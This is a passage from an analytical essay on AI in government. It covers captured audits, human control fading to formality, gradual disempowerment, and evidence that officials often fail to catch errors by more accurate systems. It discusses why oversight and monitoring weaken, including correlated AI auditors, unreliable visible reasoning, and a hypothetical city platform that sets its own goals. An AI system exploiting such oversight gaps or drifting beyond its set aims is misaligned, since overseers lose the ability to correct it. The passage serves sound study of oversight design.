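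Explicit aims also make it easier to see when a policy fails. Barcelona built a digital copy of the city to test its plans, and reportedly found that its blocks with limited traffic did almost nothing to reduce air pollution, although cleaner air had been one of the main reasons for creating them. A city council could still defend such blocks as quieter or safer for children, but it would have to state those aims. People also still choose what to do with a system's findings. A school authority that learns which teachers get the weakest results can dismiss them, as Houston did, or pay for more training.

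If a system had proved reliable for years under real conditions (success on past data would not count), Bello y Villarino would require policymakers who depart from its advice to give fuller reasons, have the system assess their own choice, and normally publish the results. These requirements would expose weak decisions, but they would also make it more work to disagree with the system, and busy officials might follow its advice for that reason alone.

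Language models have weakened this advantage, along with Coglianese and Lehr's similar claim about precise goals. A ministry can now ask for "a good schools policy" and leave the trade-offs to the model without stating them, so the discipline that Bello y Villarino describes would have to come from a legal duty to state them.

### What stated aims leave out

People who control a system through its aims can miss mistakes that only show up in individual cases. In 2016 Arkansas's health department commissioned an algorithm to assess how much care disabled patients needed. The algorithm cut one amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026). An official who met the patient would have seen the mistake.

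A language model that read the patient's whole file would probably not repeat that error. Cases that show the aim itself to be wrong are harder to deal with. The invented benefits agency might define its aim as paying everyone who cannot do a desk job. The man with multiple sclerosis can do one on Monday but not on Thursday, and no employer would keep him on those terms. A system could apply the definition perfectly and still refuse him. His case suggests that the test should be whether someone could keep a job, but an official has to come across such cases before she can propose that change.

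Caputo proposes that systems pass hard cases and those that raise moral questions to people. That helps, but a system can flag only the cases it classifies as hard, and by the agency's definition this one is easy. Officials could also decide a random sample of claims from scratch, or hear anyone who objects to a refusal. All of these remedies require people to work on individual cases, which the middle position can greatly reduce but probably cannot eliminate.

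### Captured and outpaced audits

An agency that grades its own decisions has an incentive to be lenient. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over American veterans' benefits, set up a quality review programme in 1998. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, examined nearly 600,000 of its cases from 2003 to 2016. The board had chosen draft decisions for review at random, so the researchers could compare them fairly with the rest. The courts sent back reviewed decisions just as often as unreviewed ones.

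Meanwhile, the board was telling Congress that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from Stanford's institute for economic policy research (SIEPR), reports that when veterans appealed decisions the board's reviewers had passed as error-free, the cases still came back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans presumably appealed the weakest decisions, so the overall error rate was lower than that. But the board benefited from a high accuracy score and had defined errors very leniently. A later review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the board had still not fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

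Caputo adds outside auditors because he accepts that internal ones may lack independence. But outside auditors can also depend on the organisations they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) reports that the organisation under audit pays for most independent audits of algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Governments could adopt both rules. Auditors would also need access to the models, which AI firms are reluctant to grant, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

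Caputo also hopes that AI systems might one day audit other AI systems and check every decision instead of a sample. But an auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same faults. Suppose a benefits system and its AI auditor each overlook one fault in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss one fault in a hundred. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss between five and six in a hundred. An auditor from another supplier would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

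Audits can also fall behind the systems they cover. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials and found that their agencies checked digital projects at set events, such as a project's launch or the use of new data, and generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task after approval. Six interviews cannot establish how governments work in general, but this practice is poorly suited to AI agents that carry out many steps across several departments. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that nobody reviews each step such an agent takes, and found no study of these systems among the public administration papers it reviewed.

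Under Caputo's rule, a material change would also trigger a check. The rule would work only if the agency knew about the change, so contracts would have to require suppliers to announce updates. His proposal also depends on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He expects this because auditors can reuse tests and checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one. He concedes that if audit costs rise in proportion to complexity, the proposal would fail and his Dossier would just add paperwork. It is too early to tell whether he is right about costs, because more than 66 percent of the audits covered by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, were still concepts or proposals.

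### Whether a court can judge the audit

A judge who cannot evaluate a model may not be able to evaluate its audit either. She might then check only that an audit took place, and so review procedure instead of substance, which is the problem Caputo wants to escape. The Regulatory Review article argues that courts reviewing human officials settle for procedure because they have no alternative, whereas an agency can choose not to use AI. It adds that the legal protection for whistleblowing officials has no equivalent for machines. But an agency that gives up AI goes back to officials who may make more mistakes.

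Evidence from employment law suggests the danger is real. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the mere existence of grievance procedures or anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They deferred most when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a court could not observe. Both conditions would often hold when a disability claimant challenges an AI system.

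Courts have already begun to rely on audits of software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratories' audits of such software with the American standard for them. All five could count as compliant, yet all fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve. It required laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they could do with little or no testing. None of the laboratories used the failures it found to set limits on the software's use. At least one court has nevertheless treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's results.

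Other courts have used such audits well. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, judges excluded the software's results because the DNA samples fell outside the range in which the laboratory had shown that the software worked. The judges only had to compare each sample with a limit the laboratory had clearly stated, which they could do without understanding the software. An audit of the benefits agency's model could help a judge in the same way if it showed that the model had passed its tests only for stable illnesses. She could then see from the man's medical file that the agency should not have relied on the model.

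## The view that human control will remain in form and fade in substance

A judge who can refuse to rely on a model beyond what it was tested for still has some control over it. Pessimists expect this kind of control to become rarer. They predict that officials will still sign decisions, ministers will still answer questions in parliament and elections will still take place on schedule, while AI systems decide more and more of what the state does. Most of these pessimists would like to prevent this.

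An office can keep its formal powers long after it has lost real control, as the British monarchy has. A bill still becomes law only when the monarch assents, but no monarch has refused since 1708. British kings knew they were losing power, and some fought to keep it, whereas the pessimists think officials might hardly notice that they are losing power to AI systems.

### The threat of algocracy

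The Irish legal scholar John Danaher gave an early version of the view in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He defines algocracy as a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what the people in the system can do. He uses the word neutrally, without implying that machines have seized power. His concern is opacity, the danger that people cannot understand the grounds on which such systems work, and he sets privacy aside.

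Danaher starts from the argument for expert rule that Estlund examined, which applies equally to any algorithm that gets better results than officials do. But he thinks legitimacy depends on the procedure as well as the results. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part and to understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less able to do either. He concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if governments had a good reason to adopt each system.

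Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so a novel may sit next to a toaster. The workers know that this makes storage more efficient. They still do the walking and lifting, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route. He fears that public officials could end up in the same position, because governments will gradually move from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

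Danaher thinks a state that treats citizens as equals must let them examine and criticise the factors its systems rely on, even if they cannot follow every calculation. It would not be enough for a tax office to tell people only that its system looks for likely tax evaders. He doubts that governments will make this scrutiny possible, because companies and agencies have reasons to keep the details secret, machine-learning systems often cannot show why they produced a result, and new algorithms are built on top of older ones that other teams wrote.

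Governments failed to meet this demanding standard long before they used AI. Danaher accepts that citizens already depend on experts to explain decisions or make them on their behalf. He calls this a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and he expects algorithms to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But if governments have been legitimate enough even though few citizens could follow their work, that work would have to become considerably more opaque before they lost their legitimacy, and Danaher does not say how much more.

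### Why resistance and adaptation may both fail

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to sabotage such systems to protect democracy. Danaher doubts this would work, because the technology that collects the data is everywhere and people stop noticing it. He also doubts it would be right, because sabotage would sacrifice the systems' benefits. An understaffed tax agency can use algorithms to find evasion it would otherwise miss, and a carefully designed system might be less biased against minorities than officials are.

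He then considers four ways to keep the systems and still involve people. The most familiar is human review, which fails if nobody can interpret the system. If specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges have to trust the specialists, so rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. Drugs or implants that improved people's reasoning might bring ordinary citizens closer to the experts' level, but even the cleverest human could not follow a system that sorts billions of data points. Some activists want citizens to record officials with cameras and wearable devices, which might prove that an official lied but would not explain an algorithm.

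Danaher's fourth possibility is that everyone has an AI assistant to make sense of the government's systems. Such assistants were largely speculative in 2016, but many people now have one. He objected that large organisations would control the most useful data, that somebody else would design the assistants, and that people might defer to their assistants. In the teams of humans and computers that then played the best chess, top players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. An assistant can help a claimant write a better appeal, but it can help her understand the decision only if the agency discloses enough information about it.

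He thinks a combination of law and enhancement might succeed. The law could restrict governments to systems that experts can understand, and enhancement could then raise everyone else to the experts' level. He is pessimistic overall because no such enhancement is in sight.

### A state that no longer needs its people

Danaher's argument concerns people's control over decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why the decisions might also stop serving people. They argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power.

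Voting is the most obvious way people control the state, but governments have also had to take people's interests into account because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treated its people badly enough risked strikes, an empty treasury and troops who refused orders. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well because "they've needed us". In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit predicts that once human thinking is no longer useful to social systems, those systems will serve people less well.

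Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its policing and paperwork might have as little reason to listen to the public. Democratic procedures could continue, with politicians still passing laws, but AI systems would tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. They propose ways to measure how much influence people still have, but say limits on AI may be only a stopgap.

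Governments probably have reasons to respond to their citizens besides needing them. Pensioners no longer work or fight, yet democratic governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Most democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI made their citizens' work unnecessary. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and its army, so its example does not show whether a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

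Tom Davidson gives a different reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that if AI systems reliably do what people want, somebody will remain in charge. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful systems whether they were about to lose power, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. He therefore expects power to end up with a small group of people. He guesses that everyone losing control of well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

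This would not reassure anyone who wants the state to answer to voters, because a few human ministers and executives could ignore everybody else, unconstrained by the chain of legitimation. Davidson accepts that this is a serious risk, but he also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, though that holds only if people recognise the problem while they can still act.

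Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the scenario of Kulveit et al., every development reinforces the next and hardly anyone fights back. American screenwriters did fight back in 2023, when their union went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs are now at risk may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but one of his examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect.

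### Choices that review comes too late to reach

A government may also lose control while still reviewing every decision. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that such review is enough. Officials review a system's output, but the important choices came earlier, when someone set its aims, chose its data and decided how it should weigh competing goals.

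Santoro imagines a city that buys a single platform to coordinate its traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budget. The early results are good, so the city authorises an update that lets the system set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that are already doing well. The system sends more police to areas with many recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the system sends still more police. An official who checked any one of these decisions would find nothing clearly wrong. When residents complain to their elected representatives, nobody can fully explain how the system made its trade-offs.

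He distinguishes two errors the city might have made. A badly calibrated model is an administrative error, which technical staff can correct. Failing to decide how much equality between neighbourhoods matters compared with efficiency is a political error, which checking individual outputs will not reveal.

The example does not show that control has to fade. Santoro wants governments to set limits before they use a system, including what it may optimise, which data it may use and when it must stop and consult a person. This is close to Caputo's position. The imaginary city could also have refused the update. It gave up most of its control by accepting, which it did because the system had worked well so far.

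### Failure by success

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this pattern "failure by success". They draw on principal-agent theory, which studies how people control those who act for them. An agency adopts AI, saves money and serves the public faster, so it uses more AI and employs fewer experienced staff. After some years, too few people remain who could do the work or recognise when the system does it badly. Going back would be slow and expensive, even if the system had begun to fail or voters had changed their minds.

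Noema describes the same process in the work of a single clerk. The algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. The clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages him from doing so and partly because he has forgotten how.

Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public might react. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 1,201 people in Britain through the online panel Prolific, balancing the sample by sex, age and political affiliation. They analysed the answers of the 1,198 who had not failed both attention checks. Each participant read three descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail, in random order. For each field, the researchers randomly assigned one of five versions:

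- Human officials did the work, with delays and inconsistencies.
- AI did the routine work or made the first assessment, and the text mentioned only benefits such as speed and consistency.
- The text added that the state had become dependent on AI. In the tax version, the office had laid off many auditors, and nobody could find out why the system made errors with self-employed people.
- The text added that decisions were hard to contest. In the tax version, overworked officials approved most of them unread, and AI also handled the first stage of an objection.
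- The text added that nobody could assess how the system decided, because its maker refused to disclose the details.

After each text, participants rated statements about trust in the government and about losing control over its decisions, on scales from 1 to 7. The averages across the three fields were:

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
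| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and decisions hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and decisions hard to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The purely favourable description of AI raised trust by half a point, but it also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.48). The researchers had predicted the rise in trust but had made no prediction about the sense of lost control. The descriptions of the three problems each lowered trust below its level for human officials and greatly increased the sense of lost control. About 45 percent of responses were above the midpoint of the lost-control scale for human officials, compared with almost 82 percent for the text about dependence.

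Wuttke and colleagues describe these effects as robust in all three fields, which slightly overstates the results for trust. In welfare, the text about dependence lowered trust by 0.24 points and the one about contesting decisions lowered it by 0.20, but neither result was statistically significant. Trust in the human welfare office was already low, perhaps because the description of that office included waits of four to six weeks. Each of the three problems raised the sense of lost control by more than a point in every field.

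The experiment measured perceptions, not actual loss of control. Citizens may feel well served by a state that can no longer correct its own systems, or feel powerless even though officials check every case carefully. Some of the effect is unsurprising, since participants agreed more strongly that the country was losing control just after reading that a tax office was at the mercy of its AI system. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, so they could not test whether early success leads to dependence. They acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and that the participants were not a random sample.

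The results also raise a difficulty for the pessimists. After reading about one of the three problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of participants wanted the government to use less AI. If voters reacted this way in reality, they might force a change before the state became too dependent on AI. But they would probably hear about faster refunds first, and might notice the missing expertise only after a serious failure.

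### Paying for a way back

States have absorbed powerful experts before, including those in the American agencies whose history Caputo traces. They can also undo choices that seem fixed. Jedlička uses railways to show how early decisions restrict later ones, but the United States eventually replaced more than twenty incompatible track gauges with one standard.

Earlier experts were people, however, and they trained their successors, so a ministry that dismissed an engineer could hire another. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI may lose the knowledge it would need to take the work back. The best reply to the pessimists is that a state can keep this knowledge if it is willing to pay for it.

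Preserving the ability to return to human decisions need not take a large staff. Suppose the invented benefits agency has 100,000 disability claims a year and an official can decide 250 of them, so deciding them all without AI would take 400 officials. If people decided a random 5 percent of the claims from scratch, 20 officials would stay in practice. If each of them could train five newcomers a year, the agency could return to fully human decisions in about four years. With 10 percent of the claims, it would keep 40 officials and need just under two years. It would also have to keep its records in a form that people could use without the AI system.

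Two years is still a long time to live with a faulty system, and the agency might use another supplier's in the meantime. The harder problem is political, because the 40 officials will look more like an unnecessary expense with each year the system works well, and a finance minister looking for savings will find them easy to cut.

Both sides expect officials to keep signing, so counting signatures will not show which side is right. How often officials overrule a system is also ambiguous evidence, since a reliable system gives them few reasons to do so. Experiments can, however, show how often reviewers miss errors. One could test the claim that states will stop listening to people they do not need by observing whether governments become less responsive to voters as they collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.

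A more direct test would be for an agency to have one regional office work without AI for a month each year and record how quickly and accurately it decides claims. If the pessimists are right, the results will get worse each year until agencies consider the exercise too risky to hold, even in countries that promised to preserve their expertise. If their critics are right, the results will hold steady wherever governments keep paying for trained staff. Flint's return to human judgement shows that a city can still give up a machine-learning tool, but Flint had used the tool only briefly. An agency that had relied on AI for twenty years would be a better test.

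## Whether an official can check a system that reasons better

Review by experienced officials can make an agency's decisions worse. Suppose the invented benefits agency has a system that decides whether claimants qualify, yes or no, and gets 95 percent of claims right, while an official working alone gets 80 percent right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is as accurate as usual on the claims the system gets wrong.

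The system and the official disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. The system alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19 percent of claims, and the official alone is right in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 percent. They therefore disagree in 23 percent of claims, and she is right in only about 17 percent of those. If she overrides the system at every disagreement, accuracy drops to 80 percent, because the agency is then following her judgment in every claim. If she never overrides it, her review changes nothing and accuracy stays at 95 percent.

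With a better system, her disagreement is even weaker evidence of an error:

| Per 1,000 claims | System right 95% of the time | System right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 230 | 206 |
| Official right | 40 | 8 |
| System right | 190 | 198 |
| Official's share | 17% | 4% |

The assumption of independent errors matters less than one might expect. Even if the official correctly decided every claim that the 95 percent system got wrong, she would be right in only 20 percent of their disagreements. Her errors probably overlap with the system's, since both read the same file and some claims are hard for anyone. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, radiologists who worked with a capable AI tool often treated its prediction as separate evidence even though it came from the information they were already looking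 at, and the tool brought no measurable improvement.

### When an override helps

An official's overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, because each mistaken override adds an error. She does not have to act on every disagreement, but she has to choose very well which ones to act on. In 1,000 claims, the 95 percent system makes 50 errors. If she reverses 20 of those and only 19 of the 950 correct decisions, the net gain is one correct decision. To improve accuracy, she must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. With a 99 percent system, she must be more than 99 times as likely. If she reversed wrong and correct decisions at the same rates as before, she would correct 4 errors and introduce about 20.

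This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but an agency need not. Suppose half the claimants qualify, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as an unjustified payment. It could then let the official reverse every refusal she disagrees with, because she would need to be right in only one in six of those cases, and she is right in slightly more, 17 percent. With the 99 percent system, a wrongful refusal would have to be about 25 times as bad to justify the same policy.

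### People and AI systems deciding together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered accuracy considerably where the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but the combination outperformed both where people were better (g = 0.46). In more than 95 percent of the combinations a person made the final decision, as most human oversight rules require.

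One of the experiments tested AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time on their own and 90 percent with the AI's help. They could spot fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time on their own and 69 percent with help, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, officials are least able to judge when to override a system on the tasks where it outperforms them.

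Most of those AI systems were older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The review includes only peer-reviewed studies, which probably lag behind the newest models.

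The closest match to the official's position is an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In it, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot, GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. People averaged 55 percent before consulting it and 71 percent afterwards, below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

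Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the chatbot had got wrong. Judging by the overall score, they also went wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. Because the chatbot was right three times out of four, they needed to be more than three times as likely to do so to score higher than the chatbot alone. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot changed its answer during the conversation, so those corrections were not really the participants' own.

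GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's more recent GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people from an online panel. On 952 test questions, ranging from science to spotting deception, the model got 68.9 percent right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been over 15 percent, so people evidently tended to fail on the same questions as the model.

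Picking out exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to almost 78 percent. Xu and colleagues tried to find them by comparing the model's confidence with the people's, and reached 69.3 percent. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

People then saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's 37.7 percent. But they improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. An experienced official should do better than members of the public on claims she knows well, but the best models of late 2026 are also far more capable than GPT-5-mini.

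*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), an October study by some of the same researchers, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An agency that measured only overall accuracy might therefore think its review process was working while its officials were getting worse at catching mistakes. Shi and colleagues see considerable room for people and AI to correct each other, but the methods they tried for combining judgements improved little on the better of the two alone.

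### Trusting the wrong answers

Experts are subject to automation bias too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent, and experience gave only partial protection. The review also reports that recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

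Part of the problem is motivation. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to get people to oversee it properly. An official who finds one error in a hundred files gets little reward for reading the other 99 closely.

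The form of a system's help also affects how well people check it. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. As *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) explains, people given direct answers relied more on them over time, and people who had come to rely on a system then missed even obvious errors. Many decision-support systems also give direct answers, by putting a recommendation at the top of the file.

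People who do check often use poor shortcuts. They treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. An official might likewise approve a well-written refusal with six references to the file without opening any of them. She can read the reasoning that some systems write out before they answer, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for oversight.

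Officials do not defer to every AI recommendation. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment with a mock predictive policing system in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This selectivity gives officers some chance of rejecting bad advice, but makes it hard for good advice to correct their mistakes. It can also reflect prejudice, since people may be more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when it is about someone from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction comes from an algorithm or a human expert.

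Legislators have mostly assumed that officials can check algorithms effectively. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed officials' discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of them asked. London police judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment algorithms, but frequently to detain people the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

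Green notes that European and British data protection regulators have treated frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. That suspicion is reasonable, but a required rate of disagreement would be a bad target. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time and an official has to override 10 percent of its decisions. Even if she caught every error the system made, she would introduce as many new ones as she corrected.

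### Where a reviewer can still add something

An official can meet the condition for a useful override if she has information the system lacks. She may have telephoned the man with multiple sclerosis on a day when he could not get out of bed, or noticed that his file contains another patient's scan. Green mentions an encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. One evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors.

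Officials may not keep the advantage of knowing things the system does not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and concluded that its participants had probably done well because they knew things the model did not. Newer models have fewer such gaps in their knowledge. And if the official can write down the missing fact, the agency could add it to the file and let the system decide again. She would then contribute by gathering evidence rather than by overruling the system, though some of what she learns from a conversation may be hard to put into a file.

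Some answers are also easier to check than to find. A system might search 900 pages of medical records and cite the one letter that shows when the claimant stopped work. The official can read in a minute what might have taken her days to find. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, notably when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. However, the official cannot tell from the letter alone whether the system was right to disregard the other 899 pages.

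Xu and colleagues split questions into parts and gave people the parts where the model was unsure. On the questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose by 25 points for questions about long texts and 10 points for factual searches, though both figures come from small numbers of questions. Accuracy did not rise for detecting deception. In the updated meta-analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with better results, but the analysis cannot show that the division caused them.

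A system can help officials check its answers if its confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that each answered correctly 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely people were to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. GPT-5-mini's confidence was of little use for separating them, so an agency would have to test a system's confidence before relying on it.

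Appeals bring in claimants, who know their own lives best. Suppose the official decides appealed claims correctly 80 percent of the time. She will do better than the system if it was wrong in more than 20 percent of those claims, four times its usual error rate. That seems quite possible, especially if claimants can add evidence. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, its error rate among appealed claims would have to be more than 20 times its average. Appeals also don't correct unjustified payments, which recipients have no reason to contest, or wrongful refusals of people who, as Green points out, lack the means or knowledge to object.

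A second AI system could further narrow down which claims the official needs to check. Suppose the agency buys a second system that is also right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of the first's. The two disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of claims, and on these the first system is right only half the time. If the official decides those claims and is right on 80 percent of them, overall accuracy rises from 95 to 97.85 percent, even though she is a worse judge than either system.

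The real gain would probably be smaller, because the two systems' errors would overlap. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the systems would disagree on under 5 percent of claims, and accuracy would reach 96.4 percent. Claims on which two good systems disagree are also likely to be hard for the official. But she improves the result as long as she gets more than half of them right, a far easier standard than she faces when checking a single system.

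### What a useful duty to review would require

A review duty has to be narrow enough that officials have time to do it. Checking all 100,000 of the agency's claims from scratch would take the same 400 officials as working without AI, which would leave little reason to have the system. Checking only the 9,500 claims on which two systems with independent errors disagree would take 38 officials. If those 38 had to check every claim, each would have to check about twelve a day. Time pressure and complex tasks may both increase over-reliance, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

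The official should see the file before the recommendation. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms if they make a preliminary decision, and making one would also leave a record of what she thought independently. She could then read the best arguments on both sides. Recchia and colleagues found that people who did so were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly and their stated confidence became less reliable. Green reports studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, so giving her only an explanation of the recommendation may do harm. She also needs to know which kinds of claim the system handles badly, which she might learn from an audit.

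Reviewers need real authority to disagree. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* points out that a reviewer may lack the information, time or institutional support to challenge a system. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override, which may deter justified overrides as well as rash ones. An agency could reduce this pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agrees with the system. This might also make officials more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to answer to others reduces automation bias.

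Someone must also have the power to suspend the system. If an official finds the same fault in thirty files, correcting those thirty claims will not help the people whose files she never sees.

Training should include practice with a system that fails. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* says that experts often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them, and recommends testing people with AI that performs well, moderately and badly. Spatola would test whether officials still notice failures after using a system repeatedly. Green reports that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

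An agency could test its officials by mixing old claims with known answers into their ordinary work, including some that the system got wrong. It would have to count the correct decisions they reversed as well as the errors they caught. Officials who reverse 40 percent of wrong decisions and 2 percent of correct ones would barely improve a system that is right 95 percent of the time, and would make one that is right 99 percent of the time worse. The agency should repeat the test whenever the system changes substantially. If officials fail, they would be more useful hearing appeals and gathering evidence. A law that still required them to approve every decision would mainly give the agency someone to blame.

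## Who answers when an automated decision is wrong

An official can be blamed for a wrong decision without being accountable for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an official tells a body such as a court or parliament what happened, explains why, submits to its judgement and faces the consequences. An official's signature on a letter does not guarantee that any of this will happen.

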